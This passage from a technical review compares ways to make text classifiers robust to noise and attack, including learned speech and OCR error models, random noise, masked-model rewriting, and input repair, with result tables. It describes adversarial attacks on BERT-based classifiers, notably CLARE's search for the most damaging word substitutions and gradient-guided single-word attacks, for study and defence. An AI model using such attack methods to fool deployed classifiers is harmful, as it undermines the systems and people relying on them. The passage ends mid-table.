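Drawing each error independently from a table spreads errors too evenly. In the restaurant calls that Wang and colleagues used, the word error rate was 27.9%, but the recogniser transcribed 45% of the test utterances without error. If errors were independent at that rate, a four-word utterance would be error-free only about 27% of the time. OCR errors cluster too. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) found in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* that the software reads some passages perfectly and makes others almost illegible, whereas both kinds of character noise from their earlier paper give error rates that stay close to the average.

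A single-word table also ignores context. A recogniser uses neighbouring words to choose between similar sounds, so it may get "knot" right after "tied the" and wrong elsewhere. A model that writes out the whole erroneous sentence can learn such patterns. Cui and colleagues start from GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that predicts each token from the tokens before it, and proceed as follows:

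1. They run about 1.17 million recordings from three public speech collections through a commercial recogniser. They discard every transcript that matches the reference text apart from punctuation and capitals, which leaves about 930,000 pairs.
2. They join each pair into one sequence, made up of the clean text, a separator symbol, the erroneous text and an end symbol. They train GPT-2 on these sequences for 80,000 steps with 96 sequences each, or about eight passes through the data.
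3. To edit a new sentence, they feed the model the sentence and the separator, and the model writes an erroneous version one token at a time.
4. They throw away versions that sound too different from the original.
5. They train the classifier on the clean sentences together with the remaining erroneous versions, which keep the original labels.

The model's probability for an erroneous text is a product over its tokens:

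```
q(x'|x) = Π_i  p( x'_i | x, x'_1, …, x'_(i−1) )
```

The model generates each token based on the whole clean sentence and the tokens it has already generated, including any errors. For "The priest tied the knot", one sampled version is "The priest to you, you", a run of related errors that a word-by-word table would almost never produce. The model learns only from sentences that the recogniser got wrong, because the first step discards correct transcripts, so it will tend to make errors more often than the recogniser does. The clean sentences in the training mix partly offset this.

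In the third step, the program uses nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. It selects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and samples only from those. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the first two add up to only 0.85, so the program keeps the first three, rescales their probabilities to 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and drops the fourth. This removes a lot of gibberish, but it also gives zero probability to rare errors that a recogniser really makes.

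The filter in the fourth step uses the phone edit rate, where a phone is a single speech sound. The rate is the edit distance between the two texts' phone sequences, divided by the number of phones in the original. "The priest tied the knot" has 15 phones. Changing "tied" to "told" replaces one phone and inserts another, so the rate is 2/15, or about 0.13. When Cui and colleagues applied their method to translation, a limit of 1.0 gave slightly better results than 0.5 or no filter.

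Like a limit on word edits, this filter doesn't ensure that the label stays correct. Deleting "not" from "the food was not good at all" removes three of 18 phones, and the resulting rate of 0.17 would easily pass.

### Getting enough pairs

Pairs of clean and erroneous text from the right source are often scarce, so some researchers generate them. For their 2021 paper, Namysl and colleagues rendered 10 million sentences as images in 90 fonts, distorted the images and ran the OCR program Tesseract on them. They then trained a character-level network to turn the clean sentences into the misread ones.

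In *Telephonetic*, Larson, Lahlou and colleagues (2019) take a similar approach to speech. They use a speech synthesiser to read text aloud in several voices and a recogniser to transcribe the audio. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a language model's prediction is split between at each point. Training on text with simulated speech errors cut the model's perplexity on such text from 92.85 to 49.09, but raised it on clean text from 37.49 to 42.07. They did not compare this with training on random edits, and lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better classification.

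### Intent classification

Cui and colleagues tested their generator on two collections of spoken requests. Fluent Speech Commands contains instructions to a voice assistant, each with one of 31 intents. DSTC-2 contains conversations with a restaurant-finding system, in which an utterance can have several intents. The classifiers trained on correct transcripts and, when the generator was used, on four edited copies of each sentence as well. They were tested on the output of real speech recognisers. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. The gap is the difference in accuracy between training on clean text alone and training on clean text plus the recogniser's real output for the training recordings. The DSTC-2 columns use the transcripts its recogniser produced live.

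| Added to clean training text | Fluent Speech Commands | Share of gap closed | DSTC-2, live | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.8% | 0% | 84.2% | 0% |
| EDA (random word edits) | 94.8% | 21% | 84.5% | 13% |
| Similar-sounding words | 94.1% | 6% | 84.4% | 9% |
| Confusion counts | 94.6% | 17% | 82.5% | −74% |
| GPT-2 generator | 97.0% | 68% | 85.2% | 43% |
| Real recogniser output | 98.5% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |

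On Fluent Speech Commands, the generator cut the classifier's error rate from 6.2% to 3.0%. Its lead over EDA was smaller on DSTC-2, where the shares of the gap closed are less exact because the gap is only 2.3 points. On a second set of DSTC-2 transcripts, produced with a less accurate recogniser setting, the generator closed 44% of the gap and EDA closed 16%. Cui and colleagues write that both substitution methods lowered performance on DSTC-2, but their figures show that substituting similar-sounding words raised it by 0.2 points.

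The difference between the datasets may come from the recognisers. The commercial system that supplied the 930,000 pairs also transcribed the Fluent Speech Commands test set, whereas DSTC-2 came with transcripts from another system. The generator still helped on DSTC-2, so it had learned to produce some mistakes that different recognisers share.

The confusion counts came from the same 930,000 pairs used to train the generator, so a lack of recorded errors can't explain the count-based program's poor results. But the two methods differ in more than their use of context. The count-based program changed positions at random, at a preset rate, ignoring which words are easy to mishear. The experiment also didn't match the amount of noise across methods. Some of the generator's advantage may therefore come from making a suitable number of errors in suitable places, and it is unclear how much comes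 from choosing realistic wrong words.

All the classifiers used fastText, which averages vectors for words and word pairs and applies a linear classifier to the average. The word vectors had only 20 dimensions and were learned from the task's own training data. Such a classifier has no information about a misheard word unless that word appears in training. A large pretrained model already has information about many more words, so it may gain less from adversarial training.

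### Confusion tables against uniform replacement

Wang and colleagues had already compared learned and random edits on DSTC-2. The learned edits came from a confusion table built from 10,000 transcribed utterances about films, tickets and restaurants. The random edits replaced words with others drawn uniformly from the training vocabulary. Both had a word error rate of 27.9%. The researchers tested three classifiers: a recurrent network with word representations from pretrained BERT, the same network with GloVe word vectors, which ignore context, and a smaller network with GloVe vectors. The results table shows accuracy on recognised speech.

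| Added to clean training text | BERT | GloVe | GloVe, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.76% | 80.34% | 76.92% |
| Uniform replacement | 80.80% | 81.12% | 77.01% |
| Confusion table, same error rate | 80.98% | 80.81% | 79.66% |
| Confusion table, three copies at different rates | 81.05% | 81.19% | 80.81% |

The two middle rows give the like-for-like comparison. The confusion table was 2.65 points better than uniform replacement for the smallest network and 0.18 points better with BERT, but 0.31 points worse with the larger GloVe network. In the last row, the classifier also gets three edited copies of each sentence instead of one, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of realistic errors.

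Some of the benefit for the smallest network was unrelated to speech errors. With one edited copy per sentence, the confusion table raised the network's accuracy by 4.08 points on correct transcripts and 2.74 points on recognised speech. Experiments with less training data show a similar effect. With 1% of the data and three edited copies of each sentence, the BERT classifier's accuracy rose from 43.67% to 64.94% on recognised speech and from 53.57% to 73.75% on correct transcripts. Wang and colleagues did not test uniform replacement in the experiments with less data, so any source of varied copies might have helped about as much.

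The origin of the pairs had a much larger effect with BERT. When Wang and colleagues built the confusion table from DSTC-2's own transcripts, accuracy rose to 82.90%, compared with 83.03% when they trained on the real transcripts. The matching table closed 94% of the gap between training on clean text and training on real transcripts, while the best result from the table built on other conversations closed 13%. A developer whose matching transcripts are labeled can train on them directly.

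More than 90% of the BERT classifier's remaining errors were the same with and without augmentation, and most of these probably could not be corrected. In about 54% of cases, the transcript shared no words with what the speaker had said, as when "seafood" became "is serve". In another 32%, the transcript had a different meaning. For example, one caller's "no Italian food" was transcribed as "would like Italian food".

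A model that imitates recorded errors faithfully will reproduce errors like that last one, and the edited sentence will then carry a label that no reader would give it. The label can still be right for a voice assistant, because the correct answer is what the caller meant. If recognisers often turned "no" into "would like", a good classifier would have to allow for it. The same training pair would only harm a classifier of written text, because people who write "would like" nearly always mean it.

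### Character noise and scanned text

Namysl and colleagues studied named entity recognition, in which a model labels individual words as people, places, organisations or other names. Their results are only indirect evidence about classifiers that label a whole text, because a single misread word can make a name unrecognisable to the model that has to label it. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

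In the 2020 experiments, training with equal-probability character noise raised the F1 score on English news text with simulated OCR errors from 76.44 to 84.79 for one model and from 68.23 to 79.34 for a model built on BERT. Scores on clean text hardly changed. Namysl and colleagues then trained models on the real distribution of OCR errors. These models did at most slightly better than those trained with the best random noise settings, even though the test errors came from that same real distribution.

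They suspected that the character table was too crude an imitation, so in 2021 they added the network trained on 10 million misread sentences. One version rewrites each word separately, and the other rewrites the whole sentence. The results table shows the average F1 score over five runs. The network learned the errors of Tesseract 4, which is run here on distorted images. Tesseract 3 is an older version of the same program. The misspellings come from lists of human errors.

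| Noise in training | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.54 | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
| Equal-probability characters | 92.39 | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
| Character confusion table | 92.56 | 88.62 | 85.29 | 90.82 |
| Sequence model, word by word | 92.76 | 89.39 | 85.38 | 90.92 |
| Sequence model, whole sentences | 92.81 | 88.96 | 84.38 | 90.77 |

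On Tesseract 4 text, training with the word-by-word network scored 1.38 points higher than training with random noise, a difference several times the variation between runs. Random noise gave 71% of the network's improvement over clean training. On Tesseract 3 text and on misspellings, the network had no clear advantage over random noise. As with speech, the learned errors helped most when the same program produced the training pairs and the test text.

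Rewriting the whole sentence was usually no better than rewriting each word separately. The sentence-level network often performed poorly on long sentences, and context probably matters less when a program confuses similar shapes than when it confuses similar sounds.

Recorded errors can also help without a perturbation model. The entity recogniser in these tests reads its input through a character-level language model, and Namysl and colleagues retrained that language model on the misread sentences. With equal-probability noise added as before, the F1 score rose to 90.12 on Tesseract 4 text and 87.28 on Tesseract 3 text, higher than with any of the generators in the table. They caution that the retrained model may differ from the original in other ways, and they did not test it together with the generators.

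### Random noise against natural misspellings

The strongest results for random noise come from machine translation. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a model that read its input character by character and translated it into English. They left 60% of the words in the training text unchanged and gave each of the others one random error, with equal chances of a deleted, inserted or substituted character or a swap of two neighbouring characters.

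The test sentences contained real misspellings, inserted from Wikipedia's edit history (for German and French) and from corrected essays (for Czech). The next table covers the harshest test, in which every word with a known misspelling was replaced by one. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. Misspellings lower this score, and the last column gives the share of that loss that noisy training recovered.

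| Source language | Words misspelled | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, random noise | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 25% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

The gain from random noise shrinks as the text becomes cleaner. Random noise raised the score from 27.93 to 31.32 when about 10% of German words were misspelled, and from 32.73 to 32.95 when 2.4% were. On German text without misspellings, it lowered the score from 34.20 to 33.53.

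The type of random edit used in training strongly affected the results. On the harshest German test, training with deletions alone raised the score from 12.49 to 17.39, while substitutions alone lowered it to 11.99. Removing deletions from the full mixture cut the score from 23.34 to 14.96, but removing swaps lowered it only to 23.07. Karpukhin and colleagues think deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between characters, which forces the network to handle letters in unexpected positions.

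This might also explain an earlier result that went the other way. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that training on natural misspellings made translation models robust to such misspellings, but training on random noise did not. Belinkov and Bisk used random substitutions and swaps, without deletions or insertions. If that is why random noise didn't help, a weak result for it may only reflect a poor choice of random edits.

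Karpukhin and colleagues showed that training on random noise can make a model much more robust to human misspellings, even when its training data contains none. Comparing an imitation model only with clean training is therefore a weak test, since random noise might have produced much of the same gain. Their experiment doesn't show that random noise is as good as imitation, because they didn't train any model on learned errors.

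Random character noise made little difference on posts from Reddit. The score changed from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Few of the difficulties in these posts were typing errors. The posts contain new words, foreign terms, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which is five deletions away from the full word. Light random noise would hardly ever produce such an abbreviation, but a model trained on pairs of informal and standard text might.

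### Error rates from corrected essays

Teachers' corrections are another source of recorded errors. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, estimate how often different groups of writers make each of eight kinds of error, including missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong word endings and words in the wrong order. In the Czech collections, native-speaking pupils made errors in 5.8% of words and second-language learners in 22.1%. Their program draws an error rate for each sentence and applies errors at that rate, so some sentences come out nearly clean and others badly damaged.

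They conclude that the amount of noise is far more important than the mix of error types, because models trained on clean text lost accuracy at a similar pace as errors increased, whichever group of writers the program imitated. This comparison did not test whether training on one kind of error prepares a model for another. For one task, the grammatical analysis of Czech, they also varied the amount of noise in training and got the best results when the training error rate was close to the rate in the test text.

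Estimating an overall error rate takes far fewer examples than training a sequence model. If the rate accounts for most of the benefit of learned edits, random edits at the same rate should work almost as well, as uniform replacement did for Wang and colleagues with BERT. With their small network, however, learned edits did much better than random ones at the same error rate.

Náplava and colleagues also tested a Czech–English translation model on 2,223 sentences containing their writers' own mistakes. Training on simulated errors raised the BLEU score from 43.3 to 47.0. The model trained on clean text scored 50.9 on manually corrected versions of the same sentences, so training on simulated errors recovered about half the loss. The experiment did not include a comparison with random noise, so it doesn't show whether estimating the error types from essays helped.

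Another option is to correct the text before it reaches the model. For translation, this was less effective than noisy training, scoring 44.1. Náplava and colleagues found that correction worked better than noisy training for named entity recognition and grammatical analysis, where labelled data were scarcer. Namysl and colleagues found the opposite for entity recognition on scanned text. On the Tesseract 4 text, their best corrector reached an F1 score of 85.80, lower than even training with equal-probability noise, which reached 88.01. However, Náplava and colleagues used a neural model trained to fix grammatical errors, while Namysl and colleagues used an ordinary spell checker.

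### Work since 2021

A short search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeats the comparison of learned and random edits on a classifier built from a current language model. The experiments described so far are therefore evidence about older models. Because the gains with BERT were small, fastText's large gains may not carry over to current models.

Imitation models are still used, mainly to train systems that correct errors. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey of ways to improve recognisers' output, describes a method that extracts error patterns from real transcripts and uses a large language model to write new sentences with similar mistakes. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) gets its errors from synthesised speech and makes them more varied by using partly trained versions of the recogniser.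 It combines these errors with random token substitutions.

*KeySense* (2026) takes its errors from people typing with ten fingers on a touchscreen. Its error model fits a distribution to where fingers land around each key and simulates accidental touches by resting fingers. The paper then trains a language model on the simulated typing to recover the intended text. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) instead generates typos with hand-written rules based on keyboard layouts and uses human raters to judge how realistic the typos are. It uses these typos to test language models, not to train them.

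Training on plain character noise still helps newer models to some extent. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares two versions of BERT trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For one version, half of the matching pairs were a clean text and a copy with character noise. At a noise level of 10%, that version retained 59% of its clean performance, compared with 52% for the other. The training helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against character errors equally well and kept the model robust to word errors. The paper also tests several large language models after further training on noisy text. On a measure of how far the output shifts, this training reduced the effect of character noise from 0.30 to 0.17 but barely changed the effect of word noise.

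## Experiments with models that mask and rebuild text

Reconstruction models need only ordinary text, so they can be used for the many tasks that lack the recorded errors imitation models depend on. A developer hides some words in a labelled text and has a masked language model fill the gaps.

### One step of corruption and rebuilding

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, made five new copies of every training text in this way. (The name stands for Self-Supervised Manifold Based Data Augmentation.) Making a copy takes three steps:

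1. The program picks a share of the tokens at random, between 5% and 60% depending on the dataset. It corrupts these as in BERT's pretraining, which masks most of them and leaves 10% unchanged.
2. A pretrained masked language model rebuilds the text, sampling words from its predicted probabilities.
3. The copy either keeps the original label or gets a new one from a classifier trained on the original texts.

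If c is the corrupted text, the first two steps make up the perturbation model:

```
q(x'|x) = Σ_c  corrupt(c|x) · rebuild(x'|c)
```

The program never has to calculate this sum, because drawing a c and then an x' already gives a sample from q.

The method comes from research on denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to recover clean data from corrupted data. Repeatedly corrupting and rebuilding the latest version of a text produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. Ng and colleagues cite a proof that, with enough training data, the texts in such a chain eventually follow roughly the same distribution as real text. The starting text doesn't affect that distribution, so a long chain that starts with a negative restaurant review could reach a positive one, or a text on another subject. SSMBA makes each copy by corrupting and rebuilding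 the original only once, so the original label is much more likely to still fit.

One step can still change a text substantially. To train a recurrent network on Yelp restaurant reviews, the program corrupted 60% of tokens and kept the original labels. At that rate, each copy of "the food was not good at all" has a 54% chance of losing its "not" before rebuilding, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of five copies loses it. The rebuilding model may well restore the word, especially if "at all" remains. Ng and colleagues chose these settings based on accuracy on held-out reviews. The reviews average 138 tokens, so most of them probably express the diner's opinion more than once, and a lost "not" matters less than it would in a seven-word text.

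### Tests in new domains

Ng and colleagues trained each classifier on one domain, such as one category of Amazon products, and tested it on the others. The test texts contain no added errors or attacks, so the results show how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar subjects and styles. They are only indirect evidence of how well the classifiers handle edited text.

The table gives accuracy outside the training domain. The sentiment columns show averages over four collections of product, restaurant and film reviews. MNLI and ANLI are inference tests in which a RoBERTa classifier decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Conditional BERT is a masked model that also uses the label when it fills a gap. Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back.

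| Added to training | Sentiment, recurrent network | Sentiment, convolutional network | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.17% | 67.63% | 80.61% | 43.80% |
| EDA (random edits) | 63.55% | 65.65% | 80.34% | 42.77% |
| Conditional BERT | 66.57% | 67.49% | 80.34% | 43.53% |
| Back-translation | 66.53% | 67.89% | 80.99% | 42.89% |
| SSMBA | 67.31% | 68.33% | 82.44% | 43.80% |

SSMBA beat EDA in every column, by 1.0 to 3.8 points. In the sentiment tests, though, most of that lead came from EDA scoring worse than no augmentation, which SSMBA beat by only 1.1 and 0.7 points. Wei and Zou had reported small gains from EDA even with full training sets. Ng and colleagues tuned SSMBA's corruption rate and labelling for each dataset but used published implementations of the other methods, so EDA might have done better with more careful settings.

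The only comparison with word dropout is in translation, measured in BLEU. RAML adds random noise to the target sentence, and SwitchOut adds it to both the source and target sentences.

| Added to training | German–English, same domain | German–English, medical texts to other subjects | German–Romansh, to blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.70 | 10.24 | 12.23 |
| Word dropout | 34.43 | 10.15 | 12.23 |
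| RAML | 35.00 | 10.10 | 12.49 |
| SwitchOut | 35.28 | 9.27 | 13.59 |
| SSMBA | 36.10 | 10.65 | 14.67 |

Word dropout did not help here, but the comparison with SSMBA changes both the way the text is perturbed and the translation it is paired with. SSMBA's copies get new translations from an already trained model, while word dropout keeps the original translation, and training on another model's output can help by itself.

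### Old labels and new ones

The same problem affects the classification results. A "hard" new label is the trained classifier's top choice, and a "soft" one is its full set of probabilities, such as 70% negative and 30% positive. SSMBA had its clearest success on MNLI, where the copies had soft labels.

In a closer study of baby product reviews, also with soft labels, accuracy in new domains peaked when the program corrupted 45% of tokens. Even with 95% corrupted, accuracy was still higher than with ordinary training. At that rate, only about 15% of a review's tokens are intact before rebuilding, so the copy has little to do with the review. Some of the gain there probably comes from training on extra text with a classifier's labels, whatever the text is. On inference tasks, however, heavy corruption lowered accuracy below that of ordinary training.

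Soft labels gave the best results in this study when the labelling classifier was accurate enough, but a poor one made results worse. On ANLI, however, new labels helped even when they came from a weak classifier.

New labels are riskier when the aim is robustness to edits. Suppose a classifier wrongly changes its answer to "positive" when "good" becomes "tasty" in the diner's complaint. The old label, negative, is still correct for the edited copy. If that classifier relabels the copy as positive, training on it reinforces the mistake that the training was supposed to remove.

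The quality of the masked model hardly mattered. Gains were 0.73 points with a model of 82 million parameters and 0.78 with one of either 125 or 355 million. The main drawback was training time, which rose about fivefold with five copies per text.

### Replacing, inserting and merging

SSMBA chooses positions at random. In CLARE, the attack that left CERT-ED's accuracy unchanged on satirical news, a search chooses them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, describe three operations, shown here on part of a news report about "the government's cybersecurity chief":

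| Operation | Input to the masked model | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's (mask) chief | the government's security chief |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity (mask) chief | the government's cybersecurity program chief |
| Merge | the government's (mask) | the government's consultant |
| Merge, keeping one word | the government's (mask) | the government's chief |

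A masked model puts exactly one token in each gap, so it cannot delete a word by leaving the gap empty. Merging makes deletion possible by replacing two neighbouring words with one mask. If the model fills the gap with one of them, the other disappears, as in the last row. Li and colleagues allow merges only within noun phrases because the results are more grammatical, so CLARE can't delete "not" from "not good", although it can replace "not" with another word.

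For each operation, the program builds a set Z of acceptable words and picks the most damaging:

```
Z  = { z :  p(z | masked text) > k   and   similarity(x, x_z) > ℓ }
z* = the word in Z that gives the correct label the lowest probability
```

Here x_z is the text with z in the gap. CLARE keeps the best operation at each position and applies these operations one at a time, most damaging first, until the classifier misclassifies the text. Unlike an adversarial generator, the masked model is not trained against the classifier, and only the search makes the edits adversarial. On AG News, CLARE succeeded in 79.1% of its attacks on a BERT classifier and changed 6.1% of the words on average, while TextFooler succeeded in 56.1% of its attacks and changed 23.3% of the words.

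Li and colleagues then ran CLARE on the training texts, added the altered texts to the training data, retrained the classifiers and attacked them again. Each cell shows the figure before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all training data | 95.0% → 94.8% | 79.1% → 61.1% | 6.1% → 11.2% |
| Convolutional network, all data | 91.2% → 90.7% | 92.7% → 82.4% | 5.0% → 5.8% |
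| BERT, 10% of data | 92.5% → 92.5% | 96.1% → 83.8% | 5.4% → 13.0% |
| Convolutional network, 10% of data | 83.6% → 85.6% | 99.0% → 95.5% | 5.6% → 5.9% |

If the success rate counts only texts that the classifier first got right, the first row implies that BERT's accuracy under attack rose from about 20% to 37%. This improvement came with little loss of clean accuracy, but most attacks still succeeded. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on random edits, and the same program generated both the training edits and the test attack.

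### Likely words and wrong labels

A masked model may fill a gap with an antonym, which occasionally produces a wrong label in SSMBA. A search such as CLARE's makes wrong labels more likely. In a made-up example of this, the text is "the food was good", the label is positive, and k is 0.01.

| Candidate for "good" | Masked model's probability | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
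| great | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| fine | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| bad | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| turquoise | 0.000001 | 0.60 |

The probability threshold removes "turquoise" but keeps "bad", which the search then tends to select. Only the similarity threshold can still reject "bad". It compares the two texts using vectors from a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. In a long review, changing one word may barely change the vector, even if the new word is an antonym.

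Li and colleagues removed each filter in turn on AG News:

| Filters | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| No similarity threshold | 82.4% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No probability threshold | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The probability threshold blocks far more attacks than the similarity threshold. It also does more to keep the edited text close to the original, even though that is the similarity threshold's purpose. One reason may be that CLARE checks the similarity of each edit separately, so several edits can each pass but together leave the text well below the threshold.

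A strict filter keeps mislabelled copies out of the training data, but it also removes clumsy edits that a real attacker might use, so the classifier does not train on them.

In one example from Li and colleagues that passed both filters, a woman says a magic word "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "nothing unexpected happened", which leaves open whether the spell worked. This could affect the label, because the task is to judge a second sentence about the spell's failure. In another example, CLARE changed "live television" to "cable television" in a story about mobile phones. That alters a fact but not the topic, so the label stays correct.

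Human judges gave edited news stories their original label 68% of the time, compared with 71% for unedited stories, which suggests that CLARE did little harm to the labels. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, where they asked people more directly whether attacks had preserved the original label. People said CLARE had preserved it for 82% of news stories and 83% of film reviews. The remaining 17% or 18% would carry wrong labels if they were added to training data.

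### Single-word substitutions

Xu and colleagues noticed that many successful attacks change only one word, including 66% of CLARE's on film reviews. They define two measures of this weakness:

```
κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label
       changes when w replaces some word in the text
ρ    = 1 − (average of κ(w) over the vocabulary)
```

If a vocabulary had three words with κ values of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, ρ would be 0.88. Finding κ exactly for a BERT classifier meant putting every word of the vocabulary into every position of about 1,000 training texts from AG News, which took 197 GPU-hours. In that sample, 95% of words could change the prediction for at least 6.5% of texts, and the top 0.1% could do so for at least 38.7%. The classifier repeatedly relabelled business stories as technology stories when "online" was added. A faster method uses the classifier's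 gradient to guess which substitutions will work and tests only those. The result is an upper limit on ρ.

ρ counts every change of prediction, including the correct change when "bad" replaces "good". A ρ of 100% would not be a good result, because the classifier would have to ignore every single-word negation and antonym in the texts tested.

Their defence, SP-Defense, uses the gradient to choose a one-word substitution for each text in half of every training batch. The other half is a random mixture of original texts, texts with one random substitution, and texts with a word that is much more common under other labels. The edited copies keep their original labels, and no filter checks whether those labels are still correct. For example, a favourable review may get a word typical of bad reviews and still be labelled favourable.

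The table shows how often their own single-word attack succeeded against BERT. A2T is an earlier gradient-based attack designed for adversarial training.

| Training | AG News | Film reviews | SST-2 (film sentences) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random substitutions | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
| SP-Defense | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

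On average, random substitutions lowered the attack success rate by 8 points and SP-Defense lowered it by 30. With DistilBERT, a smaller classifier, random substitutions raised the success rate against the film-review model from 73.2% to 92.2%, while SP-Defense left it almost unchanged at 73.4%. In 20 of 24 cases, SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of existing attacks that can change several words.

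With SP-Defense, BERT's clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. This is only weak evidence that the labels were correct, because ordinary test sets contain few pairs of texts where a single word changes the label. On film reviews, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% for training texts but only from 77.2% to 83.1% for test texts, which suggests that part of the robustness comes from memorising the training texts.

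### Stable sentence vectors

A 2026 study rebuilds vectors instead of words. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, leave BERT unchanged and train a small network on top of it. They damage each sentence by replacing, deleting or masking 70% of its content words at random. The small network compresses BERT's vector from 768 numbers to 128, and its training has two goals. One is to recover the clean sentence's original vector from the damaged sentence. The other is contrastive: the compressed vectors z_i and z'_i of a sentence and its damaged copy should be close, and those of different sentences far apart. In one direction, the contrastive loss for sentence i is

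```
− log [ exp(z_i · z'_i / 0.07)  /  Σ_j exp(z_i · z'_j / 0.07) ]
```

where the sum runs over all the damaged sentences in the batch.

To test the result, they damaged 3,000 new sentences and looked for the clean sentence nearest to each. With 90% of content words masked, the nearest sentence was the original 66% of the time, compared with 16% for the best of the other encoders they tried. With synonyms, the scores were much closer, at about 90% and 84%.

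All of these edits are random, so the study provides no evidence on whether learned edits are better. Heydari and colleagues also do not show whether more stable vectors help on any task. Such vectors might hurt sentiment classification, because the content words include adverbs and "not" is grammatically an adverb, so the network may learn to ignore it.

### Rewrites by large language models

SP-Defense chooses words using random selection, gradients and word counts, although the subtitle of Xu and colleagues' paper mentions using large language models to create training examples. Tran's (2026) software, *perturber*, uses a large language model to rewrite whole sentences in sixteen ways, including paraphrasing and changing register, and also offers a larger set of rule-based edits. The software is for testing language models, and Tran did not train a classifier on its output.

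A second language model judged whether 313 pairs of original and edited texts meant the same. It accepted 74% of word-level edits, which Tran had designed to preserve meaning, and 15% of edits that were supposed to change the content. Many attacks filter edits by the similarity of the texts' vectors, but this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with the model's judgements. The model also makes mistakes, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

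### Repairing the input

Models that mask and rebuild text can also undo edits before the text reaches the classifier. DISP, introduced by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, does this without changing the classifier. One BERT network flags the words that look altered. A second masks each flagged word, predicts a word vector from the two words on either side, and replaces it with the word whose vector is closest to the prediction.

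Each test edit came from trying 50 random changes to a text and keeping one that altered a prediction. The search appears to have used the undefended classifier, so the figures for the defences are probably for attacks transferred from it.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, edited | IMDB, clean | IMDB, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 63.5% | 94.3% | 85.7% |
| Training on edited copies | 91.7% | 78.9% | 93.9% | 87.5% |
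| Training on new edited copies each epoch | 91.9% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Spell checker | 91.7% | 78.2% | 91.9% | 87.8% |
| DISP | 92.3% | 80.8% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| Spell checker, then DISP | 92.0% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 90.9% |

DISP beat retraining on both datasets, but an ordinary spell checker did nearly as well as DISP on the short SST-2 sentences. Finding the altered words was harder than restoring them. When Zhou and colleagues gave DISP the true original for every word it flagged, accuracy on SST-2 rose only to 84.3%, still eight points below accuracy on unaltered text.

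Repair also has the weakness of gap-filling, because the context often doesn't determine the missing word. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", only the misspelled word carried the opinion. DISP replaced it with "that", and the classifier labeled the review positive.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* describes ATINTER, which uses T5, a model that reads one text and writes another. It is trained on pairs from the TextFooler attack, with an attacked text or any intermediate version as the input and the original as the output. Clean texts are also paired with themselves so that the model learns to leave them unchanged. The next table compares ATINTER with adversarial training; SHIELD, which retrains the classifier's last layer as a set of experts; and ADFAR, which detects attacked texts and randomises their words. The attack columns show 100% minus the attack's success rate. BAE is an attack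 that uses BERT to choose replacement words.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 4.8% | 33.9% | 94.9% | 18.2% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial training | 88.4% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 94.1% | 19.1% | 83.4% |
| SHIELD | 88.8% | 6.6% | 28.5% | 92.4% | 20.1% | 81.8% |
| ADFAR | 89.9% | 19.5% | 37.1% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 79.7% |
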